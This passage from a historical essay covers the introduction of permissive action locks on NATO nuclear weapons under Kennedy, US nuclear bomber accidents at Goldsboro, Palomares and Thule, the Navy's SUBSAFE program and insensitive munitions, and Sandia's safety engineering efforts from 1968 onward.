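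Three reviews by or for the military followed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found the weapons in Europe "adequately safe" given what the forces had to do with them. They argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they cared more about readiness. Norstad and the head of Strategic Air Command agreed.

General Earle Partridge's task force was more sympathetic. Kennedy had asked it in August 1961 to urgently review control over the weapons because a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin threatened to become a war. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum that summarized the findings for Kennedy, reports that Partridge considered the protection of weapons for American forces adequate but wanted stronger protection for those meant for allies. He also urged the AEC and the Defense Department to give the lock priority. The task force had not studied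 whether the weapons were in the right places during its trip to Europe, and it added one sentence approving their locations only after someone noticed that the first draft had skipped the question.

A third group, which included two Sandia technicians, surveyed NATO's weapon systems. Lemnitzer (1962), in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, credits the technicians' work on the survey with leading to a new locking device, which Sandia developed in six weeks.

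General Lyman Lemnitzer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, argued for caution at the closed meeting with Holifield in September 1962. He accepted that locks were useful in some places, but said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. He did not want American troops to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He said a device that the government "hurried through" could leave its own forces "disarmed in effect".

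He had good reason to worry about communications. One base on the committee's tour relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Partridge's task force feared that NATO's command posts were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use.

The task force also reported, however, that American units in Europe already had orders not to fire without specific authority from the European commander. If the headquarters fell, a unit that followed those orders would hold its fire with or without a lock. The lock therefore mattered in two situations: when a unit received the order but not the code, and when a unit meant to fire without an order. The first was a fair military objection, since a garbled message might carry the order and lose the digits. The second was what the civilians wanted to prevent. (A commander with advance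 permission to fire if cut off would have needed the code in advance too.)

### The warheads go first

By early 1962 the Defense Department wanted to start sending weapons again. In April it asked Kennedy to release about 1,000 more warheads, which would bring the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy agreed, but he attached conditions. He allowed no weapons for Turkish strike aircraft and no two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) on any aircraft on quick reaction alert. He also ordered top priority for locks on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, followed by locks on other weapons.

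The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records how officials explained this to Holifield and his colleagues on May 1. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the government had acted in the wrong order by selling allies the aircraft and missiles first, but said it now had to keep its commitments. Asked about the locks, he replied that the warheads would go out before the locks were installed. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, thought that work on the Jupiters could begin that summer. Senator Henry Jackson objected that sending more warheads amounted to spreading nuclear weapons and would encourage the Europeans to neglect their conventional forces. But the committee did not ask Kennedy to wait.

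### Wiesner's memorandum

Kennedy asked Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, how quickly the AEC could fit locks to weapons overseas and how much money it would need. Wiesner replied on May 29, and his memorandum is attached to Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

Wiesner listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

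1. to guard against a single "psychotic" individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

He thought existing measures already met the first objective, at least in part. He left the second out of his review, even though the law had been one of the committee's main concerns. The fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to get around the lock. He took the best equipment available and worked out how soon the AEC could install it, rather than choosing an objective and designing a lock to meet it.

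The laboratories had been working without clear instructions. Taylor (1962), in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*, described two projects he had visited as Kennedy's military adviser. Sandia had a simple combination lock that would be ready for the Jupiter missiles that fall, but it would add only two to four hours' delay for an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. Livermore's more ambitious system would also resist tampering and theft. However, it needed several more years and a special communications network, and engineers could not add it to existing weapons. Both groups had started on their own initiative and set their own objectives, and Taylor noted that nobody had told them where in the chain of command the code would be held.

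Wiesner's program relied on the simpler technology. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Some hard-to-modify bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs, for short-range missiles and for 8-inch artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. The program had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might take close to the front. This was a serious gap because soldiers about to be overrun would be most tempted to fire without permission.

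The AEC estimated the cost of five programs, each of which added weapons to the one before. The White House figures were:

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost ($ million) | Spending in fiscal 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiters in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
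| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 4 | Option 3 plus American forces' weapons in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Option 4 plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Locks for all the allied forces' weapons would have cost $10.2 million. If that covered the roughly 1,580 warheads Gilpatric expected those forces to have by July, each lock would have cost about $6,500. The remaining $13.2 million of the largest option, more than half of its total, was for weapons held by American forces.

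Wiesner also responded to the worry about readiness. He wrote that any level of command could hold the codes, including the American officer who guarded the weapon. If necessary, the government could release the codes to that officer and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today".

The words "and control" matter because giving the code to the American guard would restore the old readiness by giving up much of the new protection. Allied troops would still need the guard's help or would have to force the code out of him, which is better protection than one soldier with a rifle. But the lock would no longer restrain the American unit, so it would do little for the third objective where American forces were concerned.

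Wiesner wrote that it was "now generally agreed" that such simple equipment would not make the weapons less reliable, though he admitted that the hardware was only of "development quality". Any added part can fail, so he probably meant that the extra risk was too small to matter.

### Memorandum 160 and the installation

Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160 on June 6, eight days after Wiesner wrote. He chose the fifth option, the largest and most expensive. He asked for extra money in the AEC's budget, told the secretary of defense to propose an installation schedule and ordered urgent research on more advanced locks.

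The choice went beyond what the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted. Holifield told Lemnitzer in September that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". According to the committee's transcript, he wanted locks where foreigners might get at the weapons but saw no need for them on American ships. He also thought it premature to put them on every system before anyone had experience using them. The politicians who had started the program agreed with the Joint Chiefs on this point.

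Kennedy probably included American forces for two reasons. One was equal treatment within NATO. Holifield complained that White House, Pentagon and State Department officials kept insisting on uniformity. His example was two-stage weapons, which the government had decided not to give to allied units on alert and had then removed from American units too. Locks for allies alone would have shown them that Washington trusted its own soldiers and not theirs. The other reason was concern that American forces might also use the weapons without authorization. Wiesner's third objective refers to unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces". It is unclear from the documents which reason mattered more to Kennedy.

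The Joint Chiefs complied. Lemnitzer reported that they had submitted a schedule on August 11, with the first installations due in October. The secretary of defense also ordered a detailed study of communications from each weapon site up to the European headquarters. The European commander had to send unannounced practice release messages to the sites and correct any faults. This part of the program improved readiness, because better communications would help the forces carry out an authorized strike as well as receive a code.

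Installation remained a White House concern for the next two years. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project top priority that March. In November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for setting nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of the procedures for the locks. In July 1964, a month before Wiesner's estimated completion date, the deputy secretary of defense was still writing to Bundy about a modified installation.

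Military leaders complied but did not all agree. Three months after Kennedy ordered locks for American forces' weapons in Europe, Lemnitzer was still questioning whether the government should "move at all" on weapons strictly in American custody. The resentment lasted, and the Navy kept locks off its submarine missiles, while Strategic Air Command reportedly made the codes on its Minuteman missiles useless.

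### Why the locks went in

Kennedy's authority is the only good explanation for how widely the locks spread. The Joint Chiefs and the Joint Committee objected to locks on weapons held only by American forces, but he ordered the locks anyway. His control over new deployments probably mattered less than it first appears. Halting deployments gave officials time and a reason to make plans, but Kennedy gave up much of that leverage in the spring of 1962, when he released the warheads before their locks were ready.

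The low price and the separate budget made the order easier to give. Wiesner told Kennedy that the cost was small enough for him to decide on policy grounds alone. The services had earlier declined to pay for a safer bomb-control box in their own aircraft, but this time the AEC paid. In these documents, however, the officers objected on grounds of delay, communications and flexibility, never money, so the AEC's funding removed only an objection they might have raised later.

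Sandia's hardware affected the timing of the locks more than the decision to have them. If Livermore's design had been the only option, Kennedy would have had to wait several years and then accept locks on new weapons alone. Because a simple lock already existed, he could order one for weapons in the field while funding research on a better one. The lock he could get quickly, however, could not meet Wiesner's fourth objective. Having a working device was also not enough to get locks adopted, since no military service had asked for Sandia's.

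The effect of reversibility is harder to judge. Wiesner's assurance about releasing the codes directly answered the services' main complaint, and it meant that the President was not committing himself to a permanent loss of readiness. But it evidently did not persuade Lemnitzer, the most senior officer, who was repeating the complaint months later. It more likely persuaded the civilians that they could overrule him without much risk. It also meant that the protection depended on whoever later decided where the codes would be held.

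Civilians wanted locks because they worried about the law and the alliance. The two-key system embarrassed a committee that had promised Congress there would be no transfers, and a lock gave the United States some real custody of the weapons without taking them away from allies. Administration officials shared this concern, and at the May briefing they said they did not want detailed publicity about custody of the alert aircraft until the lock had made it "more effective".

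Some argue, with some justification, that the locks helped the services by making it politically acceptable to send so many weapons abroad. The number of warheads for allied forces was set to triple in 1962, and the committee that had complained of token custody allowed the increase. The alternatives its staff had considered, such as storing warheads away from their aircraft, would have reduced the services' readiness far more than a code. But Gilpatric defended the new deployments mainly by citing earlier promises and the nuclear weapons of the Soviet forces facing NATO. Given those pressures, Kennedy might well have released the warheads even if no lock had been expected, though probably after a harder argument with Congress.

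## What accidents changed, and what they did not

Kennedy ordered locks for NATO's weapons without an accident to prompt him. The usual explanation for such measures is that a disaster leads organizations to pay for protection they had resisted. The American weapons program is a fair test of that explanation because bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The crashes at Palomares and Thule helped end the flights that had caused them, but the bombs changed much more slowly. The type of bomb that broke open in both places still worried safety engineers in 1986.

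### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, four days after Kennedy's inauguration, the right wing of a B-52 failed in flight over North Carolina. The aircraft was on airborne alert, one of the armed bombers that Strategic Air Command kept flying so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. Five of the eight crew members survived. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up.

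The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes Sandia's investigation of the two bombs. As the first bomb fell away, lanyards pulled out safing pins that should have stayed in place until the crew chose to drop it. This started the fuzing sequence and freed the generator that powered the bomb. The parachute opened, and the bomb landed almost intact. Its arm/safe switch stayed on "safe", which prevented a detonation. The second bomb fell without a parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts that would have carried the current.

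The designers had intended only the first of these outcomes, and even that depended on a switch that had failed in other incidents. In a 1969 document reported by KVPR (2013), Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The evidence is still easy to misread. When the Archive first posted the investigators' report, its editor thought the second bomb had come closest to detonating, and corrected the error two days later.

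Sandia had already designed a modification, Alteration 197, that removed the lanyards. Stevens writes that the kits were in the supply pipeline, waiting for the Air Force to install them, when the bomber crashed. He says only that the change would have improved the way the bombs responded, which leaves open how much safer they would have been. General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, had complained about the lanyards in February 1959 because he thought another arrangement would suit operations better. Safety and readiness both favored removing the lanyards, but the bombs at Goldsboro still had them two years later.

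The accident sped up the work. The Air Force withdrew that type of bomb from deployment and kept it in storage bunkers until it had made the alteration. It also strengthened the B-52's structure. But Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that units installed a safety retrofit on time. The next routine review would have caught an omission, but usually years later.

Airborne alert continued. In March 1961 another armed B-52 ran short of fuel after its cabin pressure failed, and the crew bailed out near Yuba City, California. Both of its bombs broke loose on impact but did not explode (Grant, 2011, *The Perils of Chrome Dome*).

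Two accidents in 1964 made even less impression on weapon designers. In January, a B-52 carrying two bombs crashed in a Maryland blizzard. The Air Force team prepared to remove the bombs quickly with heavy equipment to limit press coverage. Sandia's representative, Dan Buchly, objected to moving them before anyone knew their condition. In December, a B-58 carrying bombs slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire. Stevens recalls "no particular concern" among Sandia's weapon developers about how the hardware had behaved. But in 2011, Donnell counted Bunker Hill and Goldsboro among the decade's most significant accidents because they showed that parts could behave unpredictably in a crash or fire unless engineers had designed them for those conditions.

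### Palomares, 1966

On January 17, 1966, off the Spanish coast, a B-52 approached its tanker slightly too fast and struck the refueling boom. Both aircraft went down, and seven of the eleven airmen died. Three hydrogen bombs landed around the village of Palomares, and a fourth fell into the sea. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact.

The safeguards against a nuclear explosion held. Neither detonation produced a nuclear yield, and when the Navy raised the fourth bomb after 80 days in salt water, its switch was still on "safe". But nothing in the bombs could prevent plutonium from contaminating the fields. Lewis Strauss, then the AEC's chairman, had warned in 1958 that a crash could scatter plutonium and force an evacuation and clean-up. The clean-up at Palomares took more than 1,600 Air Force personnel, and about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation were shipped to the United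 States. The US government refused to confirm or deny where it kept nuclear weapons, so press officers avoided acknowledging that the missing object was a bomb.

An Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller first met on April 1, while the Navy was still trying to recover that bomb. Its main recommendation was to study mechanical safing and, if feasible, fit it to every nuclear bomb. This would have further reduced the chance of a nuclear yield, but it would not have prevented what happened at Palomares, where ordinary explosive scattered plutonium without a nuclear yield. The same kind of protection had also turned many of the Navy's W47 warheads into duds.

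Livermore offered a design in December. Jack Howard, a Sandia executive who had led the Pentagon's part in the recovery at Palomares, urged Teller to be careful, because the design would combine safety with use control. The committee met for the second and last time in February 1967 and asked for better instruments to detect plutonium and for locators to help find lost bombs. According to Stevens, the Air Force's program for a new instrument apparently came to nothing, and the AEC paid for the one that became standard.

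### Thule, 1968

Two years after Palomares, the crew of another B-52 stowed extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. The cushions caught fire, smoke filled the cabin, and the crew bailed out over Greenland. Six of the seven men survived. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the accident records that the bomber crashed on the sea ice seven and a half miles from Thule Air Base, and that the explosive in its four bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion.

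The bombs were B28s, the same type as at Palomares, and they failed in the same way. About 700 people worked on the clean-up, at first in darkness and at temperatures averaging minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit. They removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water.

The political damage was worse than in Spain. Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, and the crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen 2004) describes how the American embassy urged Washington to stress that the aircraft had "diverted" to Thule in an emergency, even though Strategic Air Command kept an armed bomber circling above the base at all times. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) calls the result a political crisis that exposed contradictions in Denmark's no-nuclear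 policy.

The day after the crash, Strategic Air Command ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft.

### How much readiness the Air Force gave up

Airborne alert kept some American bombers in the air, where a surprise attack on airfields could not destroy them. At its routine peak, 12 armed aircraft were aloft at all times, and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 Strategic Air Command flew as many as 75 such missions a day. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote about the flights with respect. Ending them was a real loss to the Air Force, and a better safety switch could not make up for it.

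By 1968, however, the loss from ending the flights was small. The Department of Defense later gave three reasons for ending them: the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and had taken over some of the most urgent targets. Only four bombers were still on airborne alert by then. Grant dates this reduction to before the Palomares accident, although Stevens places it afterwards. Both link it to the growth of the missile force, and Stevens also cites cost.

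Four bombers with four B28s each carried 16 bombs. By that time the United States had about 1,050 long-range missiles in silos and 656 more assigned to submarines, or roughly 100 missiles for every bomb in the air. When the Goldsboro accident happened in 1961, only two Polaris submarines had ever gone on patrol, so grounding the bombers then would have meant giving up much more.

Goldsboro came much closer to a nuclear explosion than Thule did, but it had less effect on operations. If the danger of a detonation had been decisive, the airborne alert flights would have ended after Goldsboro in 1961. By the time of the Thule crash the flights were less useful, and the crash contaminated an ally's territory and was widely covered by the press. Missiles had already made it likely that airborne alert would end, and the crash probably determined the timing.

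Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, had foreseen this kind of reaction in a 1959 study, which warned that an accident could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". By his reasoning, safer bombs would have protected the alert force as well as the public. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs had called the risk of an accidental detonation of the new sealed-pit weapons a "negligible factor".

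An order to stop flying with bombs is also easy to reverse. The political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri showed in 2003 that President Nixon had secretly put nuclear-armed B-52s back in the air for a few days in October 1969 to alarm the Soviet Union during the Vietnam War. After the order, unarmed aircraft kept watch over Thule from outside Greenland's airspace, which suggests that the bombs had never been necessary for that mission.

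Changes to the bombs took far longer. The Pentagon set its new design standards within two months of Thule, but the first weapon with enhanced nuclear detonation safety entered the stockpile only in 1977. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers put the B28 on a list of four weapons that needed urgent attention because they might detonate in an accident. Senior officials had decided they could do more studies and wait for better replacements, since no weapon had detonated by accident. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. According to the National Security Archive, a Sandia history that runs to 1986 still listed all four weapons as a concern.

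Part of the delay was unavoidable. Ground crews could unload a few bombers in a day, but a new safety system had to be designed, manufactured and installed in thousands of weapons. But the officials' reasoning shows a weakness in the idea that accidents lead organizations to adopt safety features. People could interpret each crash without a nuclear explosion as a warning or as proof that the existing safeguards worked, and those who did not want to pay for new ones had good reason to choose the second interpretation.

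### USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

The Navy changed its submarines much faster after a disaster that left no room for the comforting interpretation. The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive off New England, and all 129 people aboard died. A court of inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe had probably burst, and that the water had then damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. (Some later analysts think that an electrical failure came first.)

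As at Goldsboro, somebody had already found a problem. Before the last dive, a shipyard had tested 145 of the boat's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent substandard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that, at the same rate, more than 400 of the boat's 3,000 such joints would have been substandard.

The Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive, and on December 20, 1963, it issued the rules for a certification program called SUBSAFE. The program covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and the parts that bring the boat back up if water gets in. The builder must show with "objective quality evidence" that the design, material, workmanship and testing of each part meet the requirements. This evidence is a recorded measurement or test result instead of an engineer's assurance. A submarine without it may not dive to its full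 depth. If a shipyard later opens a certified system, it must document the work and certify the system again.

Program managers, who answer for cost and schedule, cannot waive a requirement without the agreement of a separate technical authority. In 1985 the Navy added an independent office to check compliance. The Navy also made physical changes, including a system that empties the ballast tanks much faster in an emergency.

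The SUBSAFE program stretched submarine overhauls from about nine months to as many as 36, according to a 1998 article by Mark Bradley in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Attack submarines were already unavailable about 40 percent of the time, and the Navy looked for ways to get them back to sea. In 1967 it gave USS Scorpion a reduced overhaul, at about a seventh of the usual cost, and postponed much of the boat's SUBSAFE work. Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

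Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and since then had lost only Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE certified. It has lost none since his testimony. Sullivan also said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. But the Navy had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody has established why Scorpion sank.

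The comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect. Many of the early losses were primitive boats. Between the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only two submarines, USS Cochino after battery explosions in 1949 and USS Stickleback after a collision in 1958, and SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent either kind of accident. It is therefore hard to prove the program's value from the number of sinkings alone. The hundreds of suspect joints on Thresher are better evidence, because they show that the old inspection system let a submarine go to sea with dangerous workmanship.

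Even SUBSAFE depends on honest records. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted to falsifying strength and toughness tests on steel for submarine hulls. The fraud began in 1985, covered more than 240 batches, and went undetected until 2017.

### USS Forrestal and munitions that resist fire

On July 29, 1967, an electrical surge fired a rocket from a fighter parked on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, off Vietnam. The rocket hit another aircraft, whose fuel spilled and ignited. About a minute and a half later, a bomb exploded in the flames and killed many of the trained firefighters. More bombs then exploded, and 134 men died in all.

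A safety pin should have kept the rocket from firing, and so should a rule that crews connect its firing cable only once the aircraft had reached the catapult. To launch strikes faster, officers on the ship had let crews connect the cable earlier and had relied on the pin, which probably came out in the wind. The bombs were also a compromise. Newer ones could withstand a fuel fire for longer, but the air war had used them up faster than factories could replace them, so the day before the fire Forrestal had taken on old bombs with a more sensitive explosive.

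Forrestal was one of three such disasters in a little over two years. A fire that began with a flare had killed 44 men on USS Oriskany in 1966, and exploding rockets and bombs killed 28 on USS Enterprise in 1969. The Navy soon began training whole crews to fight fires and improved the foam systems on its flight decks. In the 1970s it began coating bombs with a material that delays heating. Changing the explosive itself took longer. The Navy adopted a formal policy on "insensitive munitions" only in 1984, three years after a missile warhead exploded during a deck fire on USS Nimitz. The other services followed, and in 2001 Congress required by law that munitions be safe against accidental stimuli "to the extent practicable".

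The standard tests, which NATO countries share, permit a munition to react but limit how violently:

| Test | What it imitates | Worst reaction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast heating | A fuel fire around the munition | Burning |
| Slow heating | A fire in a neighboring compartment | Burning |
| Bullet impact | Heavy machine-gun fire | Burning |
| Fragment impact | A piece of a bursting shell or bomb | Burning |
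| Sympathetic reaction | The detonation of an identical munition nearby | Explosion short of detonation |
| Shaped-charge jet | A hit from an anti-tank weapon | Explosion short of detonation |

Designers often pass the heating and impact tests by setting the explosive crystals in a rubbery plastic. In PBXN-109, which the Navy uses in bombs, this binder makes up about 16 percent of the weight and contributes much less to the blast than the explosive it displaces. Such fillings also cost more than the melted TNT mixtures they replace. But IMX-101, which the Army approved for artillery shells in 2010, roughly matches TNT's performance and is much harder to set off.

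Many munitions still fail at least one test. Rocket motors are especially hard to make pass because they are designed to burn quickly. The Pentagon lets a program buy noncompliant munitions if senior officers approve a waiver, and since the mid-2000s it has handled these waivers through plans that also describe how the program will improve its munitions. Waivers keep weapons in production, but they also mean that the Pentagon can keep buying a munition that has failed the same required test for years.

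The Navy and the Air Force accepted different costs depending on who would be near the bombs. Sailors sleep a few decks away from a carrier's magazines, so the Navy paid for the less sensitive filling. The Air Force, which could store bombs in bunkers far from its barracks, kept using a cheaper TNT mixture in bombs of the same type.

### Whether organizations learn from accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however well people manage them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding parts and interactions. Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and added that learning from accidents is difficult, because their causes are often ambiguous, the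 people who write the reports may be the ones who would take the blame, and secrecy keeps the evidence from others who could use it.

Thule was one of Sagan's main cases. The bomber was above the base to guard against false alarms. It watched a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack, and if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or the equipment had merely failed. If the bomber had crashed on the base and its bombs had detonated, headquarters would have lost the radar and the observer at the same moment, as in a real attack, and could have mistaken the accident for one.

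Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, had drawn more hopeful conclusions from organizations that ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents. In the 1980s they studied air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers. On the carriers they found constant training, close attention to small errors, and a flight deck where even a junior sailor could stop a landing. After Sagan's book was published, La Porte complained that it had made their work a straw man. He said they had described how some organizations achieve unusually good records and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident.

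With that correction, the two schools disagree more about how far organizations can be trusted to learn from near misses than about whether disasters are possible. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion does not settle the question. Donnell's 32 accidents without a nuclear yield are statistically compatible with a chance of detonation as high as about 9 percent per accident, and some involved early weapons that had no nuclear capsule installed. The record is too short to show whether the official limit of one in a million was met or missed by a wide margin.

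Sagan's account fits the bombs better. In 1959 Carlson had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services, and he asked the Pentagon to set up a regular way to pass it to the AEC. In 2001 classification rules still kept the unclassified edition of Stevens's history from discussing what investigators had found in the Goldsboro bombs. The committee that met after Palomares mainly recommended protection against an event that had not happened there. The Air Force was slow to install a modification that its own commander had reason to want.

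SUBSAFE is the best evidence for the other side, and it shows that secrecy by itself does not prevent learning. The Navy kept most of the Thresher inquiry's records from the public until a lawsuit forced their release, beginning in 2020. But the engineers who could fix the submarines worked for the Navy and knew what the inquiry had found. They could also keep a submarine from diving to its full depth until its builder produced evidence that it was safe. Scorpion's safety work had been postponed when it was lost, which suggests that pressure for readiness could still easily override the engineers.

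The carriers' record supports both schools. Officers on Forrestal relaxed a safety rule to launch aircraft faster, as Sagan would expect. The Berkeley researchers went aboard carriers well over a decade later, and the careful crews they admired followed practices that the Navy had improved after its fires. The Navy did learn, but it took three disasters, and most of what it learned concerned how crews fought fires and handled weapons. It changed the explosives in its bombs later and less completely.

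Accidents seem to produce lasting changes in equipment when the damage is undeniable and the organization that suffered it also controls the fix. In the weapons program, the armed services had the accidents, but the AEC's laboratories designed the bombs. After the fire at Bunker Hill, the Air Force sent the wreckage to an AEC facility, but until 1968 Sandia had no group responsible for working out what such accidents meant for the design of other weapons.

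## Engineers inside the weapons laboratories press for safer designs, 1968–1990

Sandia created a safety group in 1968. By 1972 the group had developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), and it soon persuaded its colleagues to put the system into new weapons. Getting older weapons rebuilt or retired was much harder, and a missile that Sandia formally questioned in 1974 stayed on alert until 1990.

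Much of the story comes from Stevens, who led the safety group. His history was an internal document until the National Security Archive (2022) got it released, so he had little reason to flatter Sandia for the public's benefit. But he wrote partly from memory about his own friends and rivals, and he retired in 1985, before the dispute over the missile reached its height.

### The memo that Sandia recalled

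In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore branch, wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that Sandia assigned far more people to making sure weapons would work than to making sure they were safe. Managers recalled the memo, kept a single copy on file and told Brumleve to support his views with specific cases. He wrote a new version, but his department manager, Robert Peurifoy, who later led the campaign for safer weapons, declined to publish it.

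Stevens thought the title of Brumleve's memo was accusatory and feared that it would help Sandia's critics, though he admits that people could see the recall as suppression of dissent. The memo still had an effect. Jack Howard, the new vice president for weapon development, circulated it to selected reviewers. In February 1968, a month after the Thule crash, he convened what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety.

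Howard then put Stevens in charge of a new safety department. Stevens remembers asking for about six engineers of his own choosing and enough money for two years. In return, Sandia could disband the group if it failed to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude, rather than by tens of percent. He was never sure that Howard had accepted this bargain, but he told his staff about it anyway.

### Persuading people with burned hardware

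The department was separate from the teams that developed weapons. Some senior managers called it Sandia's "conscience" and "police", but Stevens rejected both labels. He insisted that the project engineer and the managers above, up to Sandia's president, were responsible for a safe design. The safety specialists invented devices, urged project teams to use them and gave advice, but they could not certify or reject a design. This kept project engineers from treating safety as somebody else's job, but it also meant that the specialists had to persuade them to make designs safer.

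Stevens did not want those arguments to depend on calculated probabilities. Military contractors were claiming that some accidents had less than a one in ten billion chance of happening, but they had no data that could support such figures. To test whether a full calculation was possible, his staff analyzed an imaginary electric stove with switches like those in early weapons. Sandia's fastest computer found far more ways for the stove to fail than anyone could check.

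The group therefore began asking whether it could build a system that would behave in a fire as predicted, rather than how a given system would behave. Stevens wanted the engineers to be able to put the hardware on a table, say what it would do and invite skeptics to prove them wrong.

Stan Spray, who led the design work, and Sandia's materials specialists heated and overloaded common weapon parts. They found that the plastic around a circuit board could char and begin to conduct electricity, so current could flow between circuits meant to be separate. One of the damaged boards came from the W72, a warhead Sandia had just finished developing for the Walleye glide bomb. The laboratory immediately urged the government to stop production and recall the few warheads already delivered, then fixed the problem by adding fuses.

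Stevens lists earlier cases in which the laboratories initiated retrofits of their own weapons, even though this meant admitting a mistake. Long careers probably encouraged this. According to Stevens, the joke at Sandia was that you couldn't bury your past mistakes deep enough. An engineer who designed a bomb was likely to still be at Sandia when its faults appeared, while military officers usually changed posts every few years.

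Civilian experts could also dissent formally. Each weapon system had a safety study group, made up mostly of officers, and any voting member could attach a minority opinion to its report. In 1970 Richard Shay, the AEC's member on a review of the Polaris A3 missile, warned that a knowledgeable sailor could get through the metal shields around the launch circuits and start a missile's engine. Two military members agreed at first but withdrew their support when the Navy proposed some immediate fixes. Shay held out, and Sandia's metallurgists helped him demonstrate how easily someone could penetrate the shielding. The Navy eventually had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

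### Why a threshold helps, and what it discourages

In March 1968, Carl Walske set limits on the chance of a premature detonation, which gave the safety group a target. Earlier requirements typically limited that chance to one in a million without specifying whether this was per weapon, per year or per accident. Walske worried that people would read it as per weapon. With 10,000 weapons, the national risk would then be about one in 100, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident, and the new wording made this explicit.

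A fixed safety limit takes safety out of the competition between designs. Suppose two laboratories are competing to build a warhead and one adds a ten-pound safety barrier. The military customer wants a light warhead, so the careful laboratory may lose the work and leave out the barrier next time. If both have to meet the same limit and need the barrier to do so, neither loses by including it. The "no premium for safer" rule, which gave a design no credit for being safer than the limit required, served the same purpose.

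The drawback of such limits is that designers have little reason to go beyond them. From 1968 to 1970, in a study called Project CRESCENT, Sandia and Los Alamos tried to design a bomb that would be as safe as practicable in an accident. To keep its high explosive from detonating in a crash, they needed a much stronger case, which made the bomb several inches wider and heavier. Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it. Walske's limits did not require the heavy case because they covered nuclear detonations but not scattered plutonium. Work continued on CRESCENT's new arming switch, which helped prevent a nuclear detonation. Engineers later looked to less sensitive explosives to solve the plutonium problem.

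A limit also needs somebody to enforce it. In 1972 the Army told Walske that it had applied his one-in-a-million limit only to the warheads of its new antiballistic missiles and had allowed a higher risk for each complete weapon. Walske objected that he had meant it to cover the whole weapon. The chairman of the Army's safety study group then said that his group did not recognize any numerical limits.

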